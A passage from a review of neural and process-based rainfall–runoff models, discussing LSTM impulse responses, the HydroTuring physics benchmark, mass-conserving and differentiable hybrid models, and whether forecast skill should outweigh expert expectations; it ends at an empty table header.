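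This disagreement doesn't prove that the LSTM was wrong. The process-based models are built on much the same expertise as the expected answer, so they could share its mistakes, and the LSTM might have learned from other catchments how vegetation and soil adapt to heat. Reichert and colleagues therefore retrained the network in several ways. The problem remained when they removed catchment attributes such as elevation, which the network could use as a substitute for temperature. But when they left the higher catchments out of the training set and used only the 211 with a mean elevation below 300 metres, the network predicted lower flow under warming almost all the time, as the experts expected. Every version fitted the record very well, so the usual scores did not show that even the sign of the response depended on the choice of training catchments.

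Reichert and colleagues conclude that the error probably came from the training rather than from the experts. The reversal alone doesn't quite establish this, because a network trained only on lowland catchments also couldn't learn from other catchments how landscapes adapt. But it would be strange for adapting vegetation to add water during floods. It seems more likely that the network learned from snowy catchments that warmth brings more water, which is true there, and partly applied that rule where there is no snow. If so, the result weakens the case for internal agreement, in which a rule shared by hundreds of catchments was taken as a sign that the rule was right.

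In the snowy catchments, all the models responded in the expected direction, but the LSTM's responses were smaller and smoother. Reichert and colleagues could not tell which model was closer to the truth, because the experts had predicted only the direction.

### The response to a single pulse

An impulse response function gives the change in flow on each day after a brief pulse of one input, so it describes the size and timing of the response as well as its direction. If a bucket releases a tenth of its water to the river every day and nothing evaporates, an extra 10 mm of rain adds 1 mm to the river's flow on the first day after the rain, 0.9 mm on the second, 0.81 mm on the third, and so on. Dividing this series by 10 mm gives the bucket's impulse response to rain.

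For a more complicated model, an experimenter can run it with and without a storm and subtract one flow record from the other. Kirchner (2024), in *Characterizing nonlinear, nonstationary, and heterogeneous hydrologic behavior using ensemble rainfall–runoff analysis (ERRA)*, calls this effect tracking. In the simplest case, the flow is the sum of the responses to all the earlier rain:

$$Q_j = \sum_{k=0}^{m} R_k\, P_{j-k}\, \Delta t$$

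Here $Q_j$ is the flow at time step $j$, $P_{j-k}$ is the rainfall rate $k$ steps earlier, $\Delta t$ is the length of a step, and $R_k$ is the response after a delay of $k$ steps. Hydrologists have used a version of this equation, the unit hydrograph, since the 1930s.

The classical version assumes that a millimetre of rain always has the same effect, which is false for most rivers. Kirchner illustrates this with a two-store model that receives ten identical storms. Storms that fall on wet ground produce larger responses. The eighth storm affects the flow most during the ninth, because the water it left behind makes the catchment respond more strongly to the next rain. A realistic $R_k$ therefore has to vary with rainfall intensity and ground wetness.

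Bayati, Ameli and Razavi (2026), in *Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models*, extracted variable impulse responses of this kind from an LSTM. They use "functional realism" to mean the extent to which a hydrologist could defend the way a model works as a mechanism for producing streamflow. They examined 672 North American catchments where the network predicted flow well, and measured its responses to separate pulses of precipitation, temperature and PET.

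In more than 70% of the rain-dominated catchments, a short rise in temperature increased the simulated flow and sped up the response, even when no rain fell. In the snow-dominated catchments, the network often treated potential evapotranspiration (PET) as a driver of snowmelt. Higher PET by itself should dry the catchment, but PET is also high in the warm, sunny weather that melts snow, so the network could use it to predict melt.

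A probe for soil moisture or snow could miss coincidences like these, which occurred in a network with good scores. Some of the 70% may have a physical explanation, because catchments that receive mostly rain can also have some snow, which would melt on a warm day.

A more important doubt is that each pulse changes temperature or PET alone, although the two normally rise together. The network might have learned too positive an effect for temperature and too negative an effect for PET, and these errors would cancel when both inputs rise. Its forecasts would then be right on ordinary days but go wrong if the relation between temperature and PET changed. This is still a fault, but a less urgent one than readers might conclude from the figure of 70%. Raising both inputs together would show how much of the error remains in realistic weather.

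Bayati and colleagues discuss several possible causes. Seasons make it hard to separate the effects of different inputs, the model may lack a relevant driver or process, and training mixes catchments that work in different ways. The retraining experiment by Reichert and colleagues fits the last cause. Bayati and colleagues also suggest simplicity bias, the tendency of a network to learn the easiest rule that fits its data. In a snowy catchment, that rule may be that high PET means more water in the river. This is a problem for the view that internal agreement shows real learning, which relies on the same tendency to argue that networks find the real process.

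### Comparing the model with the river

Reichert and Bayati both judged the network by what experts expect. Kirchner (2026), in *Assessing behavior and performance of deep learning models using dynamic fingerprints*, instead proposes comparing the network with the river. A researcher would estimate one impulse response from measured rain and measured flow and another from the same rain and the model's simulated flow, then check whether they match. Kirchner calls these responses dynamic fingerprints. The idea goes back to a 1996 proposal by him and others, and he now applies it to LSTMs.

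Researchers cannot rerun a past month without one of its storms, so they have to estimate the real response statistically from measurements. Kirchner's method fits the $R_k$ by regression over the whole record, which separates the effects of overlapping storms. The method also corrects for errors that persist from one time step to the next, and it can fit separate responses for light and heavy rain, or for wet and dry ground.

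His results from Plynlimon in Wales show why such a comparison could be demanding. In seven small streams with at least 35 years of hourly measurements, the response to rain faded roughly in inverse proportion to the time since it fell, from about 5 hours to about 1,000 hours. The effect after 100 hours was about a tenth of the effect after 10. Neither a bucket that loses a fixed fraction of its water every hour nor a single memory cell with a constant forget gate can reproduce this curve, because their responses fade exponentially. An LSTM could in principle reproduce it by combining many cells, and a researcher could check whether it does without predicting the curve from theory.

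Gao, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Dynamic Linkages Between Precipitation, Groundwater Recharge, and Runoff*, made this kind of comparison with a process-based model. They used a model of water seeping through soil to simulate the water table in an intensively farmed catchment, and it reached a respectable NSE of 0.70. But even though experts had written the model's equations, its impulse response was inconsistent with the one estimated from measured rain and groundwater recharge.

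The main weakness of Kirchner's proposal is that measured fingerprints come only from weather that has already happened, so a network could match them all and still fail in a hotter climate. Kirchner also warns that his method works poorly where snowmelt controls the flow, because when snow melts depends mainly on the energy reaching it, not on when it fell. The method would therefore do little to correct a network that treats PET as the cause of melt. For snow and for new conditions, experimenters still need invented weather and an independent idea of the right answer.

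### Thirty-seven tests in invented weather

HydroTuring, the benchmark that Li and colleagues released in November 2026, is the largest attempt to supply both. It has 37 physics tests, with 24 on conservation of water, 7 on conservation of energy and 6 on the movement of water in channels. Eighteen of the tests compare two or more runs of the same case. In one, the air becomes 3 °C warmer while the rain stays the same, and runoff must fall by at least a tenth of the increase in evaporative demand. In another, an extra storm must not lower the flow on any later day.

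Paired runs are necessary because a single run can look sensible even when the model doesn't use one of its inputs. For example, a model that doesn't use temperature can still produce plausible flows and a perfect water balance. The fault only shows up when a second run with warmer air produces the same flows.

The software generates the weather at run time from a recorded random seed, so a developer cannot train a model on the test cases. The model runs in a sealed container without access to the pass criteria. Each test uses 3 to 12 seeds, and the model must pass on all of them.

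The best feature of the design is that Li and colleagues validated the tests themselves. They assembled 18 reference models that obey the relevant law exactly and built 59 with a deliberate defect. One of the defective models caps daily runoff at 25 mm, another sets its storage to whatever makes the water budget balance, and a third leaks only in conditions outside the range it was built for. A test enters the benchmark only if the exact models assigned to it pass and the defective ones fail for the intended reason. Researchers who fit probes to networks trained on real rivers have no comparable safeguard, because nobody knows the true amounts of stored water.

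The broken models also show why one run of a test isn't enough. The model with capped runoff passed the extreme-rain test on 4 of 10 random seeds, but 116 of the 120 possible sets of three seeds include at least one failure.

Li and colleagues ran the tests on 32 models: 3 exact references, 22 process-based models and 7 that they class as AI-based. Five of those seven are checkpoints from the training of a single network, so the sample of neural models is small. Of the 1,184 pairs of model and test, 474 passed, 131 failed and 579 (49%) received no score. In 499 of the unscored pairs, the model did not output a quantity that the test needed. In the other 80, the model and test differed in their inputs, time step or use of paired runs.

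Of the 28 models scored on at least five tests, only the three exact references passed every test. Process-based and AI-based models failed at similar rates, and building conservation of water into a network did not prevent it from failing other tests.

The models failed more often because they responded wrongly to a change, or because a store or flow exceeded its physical limit, than because they leaked water like the bucket. One model, for example, held 363 mm of water in soil with room for 320 mm. Of the 22 models that reported a full water budget on the main conservation test, none had an error of more than 2.5% of precipitation. This is reassuring about leaks in models that report their budgets, but it is little evidence about a network that outputs only river flow.

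Of the 131 failures, 22 came from a test that withdraws 380 mm of water for irrigation over ten years and checks that the water leaves the budget. In 20 of those 22 cases, nothing in the model's budget changed, so most of these models probably have no term for irrigation. That is a serious omission for a farming region, but it is a different kind of fault from getting evaporation wrong.

### A flood-forecasting LSTM on eleven tests

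Li and colleagues looked more closely at one LSTM, a publicly released network from the line of models behind Google's flood forecasts. The network outputs only runoff and river discharge, so it could be scored on only 11 of the 37 tests. It passed five and failed six.

| Change or condition | What the LSTM did | Limit or exact result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest storm scaled up to ten times | 35 of 526 mm of added rain ran off (7%) | At least 10%; exact bucket 56–100% | Fail |
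| Two years without rain | Flow stayed near 0.3 mm a day | Flow must decline | Fail |
| Air 3 °C warmer or cooler | Runoff changed by 0.088 mm per mm of demand | At least 0.10; exact bucket 0.20 | Fail |
| Snow falls as rain | Runoff changed by 8.4% of that rain | At most 5% | Fail |
| 120 mm storm added | Flow later fell 0.18 mm a day below the control | No fall on any day | Fail |
| Hourly instead of daily steps | Runoff differed by 73.8% of precipitation | At most 10% | Fail |
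| Same 60 mm storm on wetter ground | 16.4 mm more runoff | At least 1.2 mm more | Pass |
| Storm added on a later date | No change before the storm | No change | Pass |
| Three years of constant weather | Flow settled | Variation within 1% | Pass |
| Ten years of ordinary weather | 34% of rain ran off | 12–105% | Pass |
| Catchment ten times larger | Same depth of runoff | Same depth | Pass |

The extreme-rain result is the most worrying for a model meant to forecast floods. The soil in the invented catchment could hold 320 mm, so at least 206 mm of the added rain had to go somewhere else, and evaporation could hardly remove that much during a storm. The result is consistent with a concern Li and colleagues raise about models fitted to flow records. The largest floods are rare and carry little weight in the usual scores, so a model can learn a response that flattens above the largest flow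 in its training data.

In the drought test, the LSTM predicted an almost constant flow of 0.3 mm a day, which Li and colleagues describe as a floor learned from its training catchments. This steadiness is a problem because a store of water should release less as it empties. The amount of water is less of a problem, since the flow would total about 220 mm over two years, which a full soil could supply if nothing evaporated.

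The LSTM's response to warming had the right sign in all five generated cases but was too weak in three. The 0.088 in the table comes from one case and is just under the limit of 0.10, so it would have passed with a slightly lower limit. Its distance from the exact bucket's 0.20 is more informative, although other sound models need not match that bucket. When Li and colleagues also updated the catchment's climate attributes to match the warmer weather, the response became stronger, so part of the network's sensitivity to climate evidently depended on those fixed attributes. A forecaster who entered warmer weather without updating them would underestimate the loss of water.

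This test raised evaporative demand along with temperature, whereas Bayati and colleagues used isolated pulses. Here warming did reduce the flow, as one would expect if opposite errors for temperature and PET partly cancel. This is weak evidence of cancellation, though, because the two teams studied different networks in different catchments.

Other failures are weaker evidence about the physics the network learned. The network has no input for the length of a time step, so it treated each hourly rate as a whole day's rain. The benchmark doesn't score a model on that test if its adapter (the code that connects the model to the benchmark) declares that it accepts only daily data, so such a declaration would have replaced this failure with a blank. The snow test assumes that a catchment yields nearly the same amount of water whether it arrives as snow or rain. But winter rain reaches the soil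 at a different time from meltwater, and somewhat more or less of it may evaporate, so a limit of 5% seems strict for a real catchment.

Several of the tests were also easy to pass. An LSTM that reads the weather in order cannot respond to a storm before it arrives, whatever it has learned. The test on wetter ground is more useful because the network predicted more runoff from the same storm when more rain had fallen beforehand. It must therefore use some record of past wetness, and that record correctly increases its runoff prediction. A probe that reads soil moisture from the cell state cannot by itself show that the network uses the information this way.

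#### An average catchment with substitute inputs

Li and colleagues state clearly that all eleven results apply to the released weights combined with an adapter that fills in missing inputs, not to the full operational forecasting system. The benchmark supplies only precipitation, temperature and PET, so the team had to derive the LSTM's other inputs, such as net radiation and surface pressure, from the available weather. They took catchment attributes from the first year of the generated record or set them to the training average. The network therefore ran as an average catchment on substitute inputs.

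The choice of adapter can greatly affect the results. In an early run of another model, which combines a neural network with process-based equations, one reasonable choice for a seasonality attribute changed the relative variability of runoff from 1.1 to 0.07 and changed two verdicts. Li and colleagues accept that they cannot always tell a violation of physics from an error that arises because an artificial catchment is unlike any in the model's training data. They plan a version with invented weather but real catchments, which would remove part of the problem.

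It is fair to say that a model has failed, whatever the reason, if it breaks down under the tenfold storm or the two-year drought, because these tests are deliberately extreme and meant to show how it handles unfamiliar weather. That judgment is less fair when the inputs were unrealistic before the test began, since a forecaster in a hotter climate would still have pressure and radiation measurements that agree with each other. The extreme-rain failure is large enough to justify repeating the test with a real catchment's data, but it does not yet show how badly the operational system would underestimate a record flood.

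### Questions nobody asked and outputs nobody reported

A response test finds only the faults that someone thought to look for. HydroTuring, for example, does not yet test the full equations for unsteady flow in a channel or the pattern of water within a catchment. Li and colleagues say that a model could pass every test and still be inaccurate on a real river or break a physical law in conditions they did not try. Disturbance tests on global weather models have the same limitation. This is a good argument for examining mechanisms, because someone who understood how a network calculates snowmelt might notice a fault that no test had covered.

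Developers can also adjust a model until it satisfies a published rule, even when new weather data prevents them from memorising a test case. Li and colleagues allow evaluators to add private tests, so they describe a pass on the public ones as a preliminary check rather than a certification.

The pass marks are also choices, and the verdicts are more sensitive to some than to others. The main conservation test allows an error of 5% of precipitation, but any limit between 2.6% and 15% would give the same verdicts on the evaluated models and still catch the leaking bucket. A small change to the warming limit could change the verdict, at least for the LSTM. The benchmark publishes the measured value beside each verdict, so a reader who disagrees with a limit can apply another.

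The LSTM was not scored on 26 of the 37 tests, 24 of them because it does not report evaporation, storage or heat, and this is the hardest limitation to overcome. The missing scores count neither for nor against the model. A developer could keep a cleaner record by reporting only flow, because adding an evaporation output would give the model more tests it could fail. Li and colleagues therefore publish the number of tests scored alongside the number passed, and they urge developers to report more internal stores and flows.

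Extra outputs would help only if they were connected to the forecast. The broken model shows that a reported store can be little more than a number chosen to balance the budget, and Li and colleagues concede that paired runs make such a number harder to produce but don't rule it out. Soil moisture read from an LSTM with a probe and submitted as the missing store might also be unconnected to the forecast.

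## The view that known processes should be built into the model

The stores in a process-based model normally affect its forecast, because the river's flow comes out of them. Some hydrologists therefore want neural models to contain explicit stores and flows too. Such a model has a variable labelled snowpack, measured in millimetres. An expert can plot it, compare it with a snow survey and find the week when the modelled snow melted too early, without training a probe to locate the snowpack inside the model. Researchers can also run many of the HydroTuring tests that were impossible on the flood-forecasting LSTM, which outputs only flow.

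### Lessons from climate modelling

O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, use the history of climate models to argue for this view. They distinguish three levels of understanding. Instrumental understanding is knowing that a model passed a test. Statistical understanding is knowing how its outputs vary with its inputs. Attribution maps and experiments with altered inputs can supply this. Component-level understanding is knowing which part of the model causes an error or a success. On this scale, a response test gives only statistical understanding, because it can show that a network turns too little extreme rain into runoff but not which part to repair.

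In one of their examples, several atmospheric models of the early 1990s implied that the ocean carries heat northward in part of the Southern Hemisphere, when it should carry it southward, towards the pole. Gleckler and colleagues suspected that the simulated clouds were the cause, because the models differed considerably in how clouds affected radiation. When they recalculated the heat transport in 1995 with observed cloud effects instead of simulated ones, the direction was correct, so modellers knew which component to work on.

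The substitution worked because the models calculated cloud effects separately and those effects have a known physical link to the heat reaching the sea. Many errors are harder to trace to one component. O'Loughlin and colleagues concede that the components of a climate model interact, so its behaviour is not simply the sum of what each does alone. They also accept components that nobody designed, such as the groups of units that researchers found producing trees in an image generator. The researchers confirmed the role of those units by switching them on and off. Kelp and colleagues want something similar for Earth science. The two groups differ mainly on whether to build the components in beforehand or search for them afterwards.

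### Gates that share out water

In an ordinary LSTM, the contents of a memory cell can appear from nowhere. Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021), in *MC-LSTM*, changed the equations so that this cannot happen. If $x_t$ is the day's precipitation, their mass-conserving LSTM follows

$$m_t = R_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,x_t$$
$$c_t = (1 - o_t) \odot m_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot m_t$$

The entries of the input gate $i_t$ sum to 1, so the gate divides the rain among the cells. Every column of the matrix $R_t$ also sums to 1, so the matrix moves water between cells without changing the total. The output gate $o_t$ then releases a fraction of each cell's water as $h_t$, and the rest stays in the cell. Temperature and the other inputs can change the gates' values but cannot add water.

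In an invented example, two cells hold 60 mm and 40 mm of water, and 10 mm of rain falls. The matrix moves a tenth of the first cell's water to the second, leaving 54 mm and 46 mm. The input gate sends 80% of the rain to the first cell and the rest to the second, so they now hold 62 mm and 48 mm. If the output gate releases 10% of the first cell and 5% of the second, 8.6 mm leaves and 101.4 mm remains. Together these equal the original 100 mm plus the 10 mm of rain. Hoedt and colleagues prove that this balance holds over any number of days.

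The proof covers the total but doesn't establish which cell holds snow and which holds soil water. Hoedt and colleagues report that the cells correlate with real processes, which is the same kind of evidence available for an ordinary LSTM. They suggest that developers could use soil moisture observations to train a particular cell to represent the soil.

#### Evaporation and the trash cell

A catchment also loses water to the air, so not everything that leaves the cells can be river flow. Wi and Steinschneider (2024), in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, describe the usual solution, which is to designate one of the $D$ cells as a "trash cell". The river's flow is the sum of what the other cells release:

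$$y_t = \sum_{d=1}^{D-1} h_{d,t}$$

The network can discard any amount of water this way, which helps when the rain gauges read too high. But it also means the water budget closes regardless of the value for evaporation. The leaking bucket that scored 0.93 had a similar sink, but its output did not include the water lost.

Wi and Steinschneider's own variant, the MC-LSTM-PET, limits the loss to potential evapotranspiration and returns any excess to the river:

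$$y_t = \sum_{d=1}^{D-1} h_{d,t} + \max(0,\ h_{D,t} - \mathrm{PET}_t)$$

If the trash cell releases 5 mm on a day when PET is 3 mm, 3 mm evaporates and 2 mm joins the river. This is physically a little odd, because in a real catchment the 2 mm would probably stay in the soil. The rule also excludes other losses, such as groundwater that crosses the catchment's boundary. Wi and Steinschneider think this is acceptable for the fairly wet, gently sloping catchments around the Great Lakes, where they tested it.

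They trained the networks on 141 of those catchments and kept another 71 for testing. They then compared the water in the trash cell with GLEAM, an estimate of actual evaporation based partly on satellite data, which none of the models had received. They scored the match using the Kling-Gupta efficiency (KGE), which combines correlation, bias and variability and equals 1 for a perfect match. The plain mass-conserving LSTM had median scores between 0.53 and 0.57, the worst of any model, and on some days it discarded two to five times GLEAM's estimate of evaporation. The two best process-based models scored about 0.8, and the MC-LSTM-PET did about as well.

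So conservation alone did not make the trash cell match evaporation, but adding one equation brought it much closer. Some of the improvement may come from the data, because GLEAM derives its evaporation from PET calculated by the Priestley-Taylor method, and Wi and Steinschneider used the same method for the PET that caps the loss. The shared method cannot explain all of the improvement, because the plain version received the same PET as an input and still matched GLEAM poorly. The MC-LSTM-PET was also the neural model closest to the process-based ones when Wi and Steinschneider raised the air temperature by 4 °C.

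### One bucket with learned valves

Wang and Gupta (2024), in *A Mass-Conserving-Perceptron for Machine-Learning-Based Modeling of Geoscientific Systems*, start from a single bucket instead of an LSTM. If $X_t$ is the water in store and $U_t$ the precipitation, then

$$X_{t+1} = G^R_t X_t + G^U_t U_t, \qquad G^R_t + G^O_t + G^L_t = 1$$

Each day the store keeps a fraction $G^R_t$ of its water, sends $G^O_t$ to the river and loses $G^L_t$, mostly to evaporation. The gate $G^U_t$ sets how much of the precipitation enters the store. Training determines how each gate depends on quantities such as the amount of stored water and PET. In the simplest version, a gate has only three adjustable numbers, so a hydrologist can plot the fraction released against soil wetness and judge whether the curve makes sense. Developers can also connect several of these units, such as one for soil and one for groundwater.

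Farmani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall–Runoff Modeling*, used this design to ask how much soil physics is worth adding. They began with a soil store of limited capacity, then added moisture-dependent drainage to the river, pore space, a limit on infiltration and a moving water table, one at a time. Across 15 American catchments, the median score (a version of KGE on which predicting the mean scores 0) rose from about 0.62 to 0.77, compared with 0.80 for an LSTM. The best of their models beat the LSTM in seven catchments, but that count overstates how well their approach did, because they picked the best of 20 configurations in each catchment, apparently by test score. They also trained a separate LSTM for each catchment, which made the LSTM weaker than it might have been.

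Their result for deep drainage raises doubt about whether the drainage term represents actual drainage. Letting water drain out of the bottom of the soil without returning to the river raised the simplest model's median score from 0.62 to 0.73. It helped in arid and snowy catchments but made results worse in rainy ones. Drainage may matter more in arid and snowy catchments, but a way to remove water helps any model that has too much of it, whether because the soil really drains or because the model's evaporation is too low. None of the processes they added represents a snowpack, so in the snowy catchments the drainage term may be compensating for something else.

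### A neural network around a hydrological core

A differentiable model keeps the equations that experts wrote and uses a network to set their parameters. The best-known example is built around HBV, an established process-based model with stores for snow, soil water and groundwater. Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, describe a version that works as follows:

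1. An LSTM reads two years of weather along with the catchment's fixed attributes.
2. For each day it outputs a set of parameters, such as the capacity of the soil and the rate at which each store drains.
3. The process-based model runs through the same weather, with that day's parameters at each step. It updates its stores and calculates the flow.
4. Training compares the second year of simulated flow with the gauge record. It traces the error back through the equations of the stores, which requires equations with usable derivatives (hence "differentiable"), and adjusts the weights of the LSTM.

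The network can affect the predicted flow only through the stores, and the model outputs their contents every day. According to *Reclaiming First Principles* (2026), models of this type match or approach the skill of LSTMs while keeping a physical interpretation.

### What HydroTuring found

Li and colleagues ran their physics tests on both designs, using a differentiable HBV and five versions of one mass-conserving perceptron saved at different points in its training.

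All five perceptrons closed the water budget to within 0.001% of precipitation, as their equations guarantee. Each failed between two and six other tests, and the failures changed during training. The version saved after 27 passes through the training data failed two tests, and the version saved after 2,707 passes failed six. In the later version, doubling a storm raised runoff by 1.17 times the added rain. Conservation allows this because the extra water can come from storage, but it is hard to see why a catchment would behave that way. Four of the five also failed the test that compares runoff from the same 60 mm storm on drier and wetter ground, which the ordinary LSTM had passed. Three gave at most 0.4 mm more runoff on the wetter ground, and the version with 2,707 passes gave 2.3 mm less.

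Li and colleagues suggest that developers run the tests during training and choose a version of the model based on its physics as well as its forecasting skill. That seems sensible, but the tests would then be weaker evidence about the chosen version because they were used to select it.

The differentiable model did well where the LSTM had done worst, but it failed six tests, four of which appear in this table:

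| Change | Differentiable model | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Air warmer or cooler | Pass | Fail |
| Largest storm scaled up | Pass | Fail |
| Hourly instead of daily steps | Fail, runoff differed by 12.1% of precipitation | Fail, 73.8% |
| Snow falls as rain | Fail, runoff fell by 34.8% of that rain | Fail, 8.4% |
| 120 mm storm added | Fail, flow later 0.28 mm a day below the control | Fail, 0.18 mm |
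| Catchment ten times larger | Fail | Pass |

A fifth failure came in the test that adds rain to a run and checks where the water goes. In the control run, 8,686 mm of rain produced 10,040 mm of runoff. The extra 1,354 mm is more than four times what the invented soil could hold.

The snow result is the hardest to reconcile with this view, because the differentiable model has an explicit snowpack and the LSTM doesn't. The 5% limit is strict, but a loss of more than a third far exceeds it. The invented catchment may be partly responsible, since one seasonality attribute had changed two of this model's verdicts in an early run. Even so, the explicit snowpack did not give the model a sound response to a change in snowfall.

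### Whether a named store holds what its name says

A store that drains at the rate $Q = S/k$ releases 2 mm a day if it holds 100 mm and $k$ is 50 days. If the network changes $k$ to 10 days, the store releases 10 mm a day. A network that can change $k$ every day can therefore produce almost any flow from almost any store that contains water. The model still conserves water, but the store's contents need not resemble the groundwater or soil moisture they represent.

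Álvarez Chaves and colleagues let an LSTM set the daily parameters of three process-based models in 671 British catchments. The first was a simplified HBV and the second a single bucket. The third, which they named Nonsense, was deliberately wrong. Rain entered the baseflow store, moved up into the soil and reached the river from there. The models performed much better with the LSTM than with fixed parameters. With the LSTM, the bucket came closest to the performance of a pure LSTM, ahead of the more realistic HBV-type model. In five catchments that the team examined closely, even Nonsense did about as well as the others.

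They then looked at how Nonsense did this in one of the five catchments. Its soil store spills any water above its capacity straight into the river. The LSTM varied that capacity to match the store's contents, so the soil was always just full and new water ran through it. The three stores in effect acted as one store with a delay. In the same catchment, the LSTM also left the baseflow store of the HBV-type model unused and sent most of the water through the fast-flow store. Comparing that baseflow store with a groundwater record would have tested a part of the model that hardly affected the predicted river flow.

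Álvarez Chaves and colleagues generated the flow of an invented river from a store with known equations, then attached an LSTM to several candidate models to set their parameters. When the candidate had the true equations, the LSTM held the parameters almost constant at the true values. When it had one parameter too many, the LSTM set that parameter to zero. The LSTM varied the parameters strongly only when the equations were wrong, but the simulated flow was nearly perfect in every case. Large daily swings in a parameter are therefore a useful warning that a store may no longer represent the process it is named after.

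The team also measured the entropy of the LSTM's hidden state, roughly how widely its values range over time, to gauge how hard the network's task was. The pure LSTM had the lowest entropy in 91% of the British catchments, and the HBV-type hybrid in only 1.2%. They conclude that the added physics usually made the task harder. This is supported by the fact that no hybrid predicted flow better overall than the pure LSTM. But the measure works best between models of equal skill, and these models differed in skill. Nonsense also had the lowest median entropy of the three hybrids. The parameter records are more convincing because they show how the network bypassed a store.

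Comparison with outside data is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Differentiable models have produced evaporation that correlates with satellite estimates they were never given, which supports them. But according to Álvarez Chaves and colleagues, earlier work by Acuña Espinoza and others found good correlations of this kind even in hybrid models whose physics misrepresented the catchment.

Experts also disagree on which stores to build. *A Gated Catchment Hydrology Model (GCHM) for Physically-Interpretable Rainfall-Evapotranspiration-Runoff Simulation* (2026) tested gated stores in 50 catchments and found that a model meant to work anywhere needs at least five state variables, though fewer are enough where a process such as snow is absent. *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent* compared process-based models with mass-conserving networks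 in 513 American catchments, varying both the number of stores and the information passed between them. As its title indicates, a few stores can be enough, but the result depends on how they interact. If even the number of stores is unsettled, a record of river flow can hardly determine what each one contains.

### The cost in skill

Critics usually object that constraints make forecasts worse. Wang and Gupta accept that a constraint reduces what a network can learn from data, and claim only that it may help with interpretation and, if it is applied correctly, with extrapolation.

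O'Loughlin and colleagues cite an example of that trade-off, in which Beucler and others trained three networks to imitate convection in a simulated climate. One had no constraints, one had layers that enforced conservation of energy and water, and one was penalized during training for violating conservation. The unconstrained network was the most accurate in the climate it had trained on, but both of the others beat it in a climate 4 °C warmer. Since the penalty helped too, the gain did not depend on building the laws into the network. Unlike the penalty, the built-in layers guarantee conservation, and researchers know which part of the model is responsible for it.

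Another reply is that building in known processes now reduces accuracy very little. Xia (2026), in *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, notes that the mass-conserving LSTM and a differentiable HBV both came within 0.02 of the ordinary LSTM in median NSE. The HBV result is less impressive than it looks because the model averages sixteen copies of HBV. In one comparison with parameters that stayed fixed over time, sixteen copies scored 0.71 and a single copy 0.63. Using sixteen copies also means that an expert has sixteen simulated snowpacks to inspect instead of one.

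Xia's model, CaRT⁺, has one set of stores and no neural network that changes its parameters from day to day. It began as a simple water-conserving model with 11 parameters per catchment. AI agents helped Xia find its errors and test remedies from the literature, and Xia kept those that improved results on data set aside for development. The final version has 35 parameters per catchment. In years outside the training record, its median NSE was 0.863 on 602 British catchments, against 0.869 and 0.862 for two LSTMs with the same inputs. It scored 0.765 on 593 American catchments, against 0.751 and 0.754, and 0.778 on 505 Australian catchments, against 0.762 and 0.753. The Australian result is the most persuasive because those catchments played no part in the design. Averages of three LSTMs still score higher than averaged CaRT⁺ models in Britain and America, but by no more than 0.012.

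These results seriously weaken the claim that explicit stores must make a model less accurate. They are weaker evidence about what the stores contain, because many arrangements of stores can fit the same flow. Because its parameters are fixed, CaRT⁺ at least cannot bypass a store by resetting its capacity each day. But several of Xia's improvements rely on variables, such as a memory of past weather, that hold no water and only alter the flows between stores. An expert can look up these variables by name but cannot check them against a measured quantity of water.

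## The view that forecast skill outweighs expert expectation

Experts can rarely check a model's water stores against measurements, but they can check its predictions of river flow more easily. Gauges record flow every day at thousands of sites, so a researcher can hide part of the record from a model and test how well the model predicts it. Some hydrologists think this kind of test should count for more than agreement with expert expectations. If a network predicts flow in unfamiliar rivers better than the experts' equations do, a mismatch between the two may well come from a fault in the equations.

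In *What Role Does Hydrological Science Play in the Age of Machine Learning?* (2021), Nearing, Kratzert and colleagues call hydrologists' preference for models based on "process understanding" subjective, because that understanding has not produced accurate predictions. They tell hydrologists to "stop assuming that the world needs our theories and expertise" and to measure where each piece of theory improves a forecast. Several of them develop LSTMs, so they aren't neutral, although one co-author, Hoshin Gupta, helped design the mass-conserving perceptron.

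### Rivers that supplied no training data

Their main evidence comes from Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Improved Predictions in Ungauged Basins*. They split 531 American catchments into groups, trained LSTMs on all but one group, and predicted the flow in the group left out, repeating this until they had left out each group once. The median NSE was 0.69, higher than the scores of the US government's National Water Model and the Sacramento model, an established process-based model that had the advantage of being calibrated separately on 15 years of each river's own flow.

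Hydrologists had suggested that they had found no general laws for catchments either because each catchment is too individual or because too few measurements are available. Nearing and colleagues argue that the LSTM refutes both explanations, since it used existing data to find patterns that many catchments share. They also reject the idea that process-based models transfer badly to new rivers because these models have too many adjustable parameters. An LSTM has several orders of magnitude more, and it improves when it trains on many catchments at once, whereas process-based models do best when calibrated to a single one. Nearing and colleagues conclude that the theory built into process-based models limits their performance.

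The argument about shared patterns is convincing. The argument against theory is weaker, because the comparison shows only that the existing equations were poor, and better ones might exist. Nearing and colleagues saw "essentially no chance" that incremental improvements would let traditional models catch up, but Xia's CaRT⁺, built through such improvements, has since matched single LSTMs. That result is for rivers with their own flow records, so it doesn't challenge the LSTM's lead on rivers without a gauge.

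Nearing and colleagues also concede that the Sacramento model outperforms the LSTM in some catchments. No known property of a catchment predicts which ones. They take this as a sign that some hydrological theory could still improve the network. The LSTM's better median across 531 catchments therefore doesn't settle which model to use for a single river.

A larger test covered 5,680 gauges around the world. *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts* (2023) compared an LSTM with GloFAS, the global flood system of the European Copernicus programme, using a score that penalises both missed floods and false alarms. The LSTM scored higher at 70% of gauges for floods of a size that recurs every two years on average, at 60% for five-year floods and at 49% for ten-year floods, with ties at another 27% for ten-year floods. GloFAS had an advantage because its scores included some rivers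 and years that its developers had used for calibration.

The LSTM that failed six of HydroTuring's eleven tests belongs to the same line of models. Such networks can therefore respond badly to an invented tenfold storm and still give better warnings of real floods than a system built by experts.

### Floods left out of training

A common worry is that a network will fail on floods larger than any in its training record. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) tested this in 498 American catchments in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*. They trained an LSTM and a mass-conserving LSTM only on years whose largest flood had an estimated return period of five years or less for that river. They calibrated the Sacramento model on the same years and tested all three models on the years with rarer floods. They also included the National Water Model in the comparison, but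 could not recalibrate it.

| Model | Median NSE, ordinary test | Median NSE, rare-flood years | Bias in highest 2% of flows, rare-flood years | Timing error of peaks, rare-flood years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
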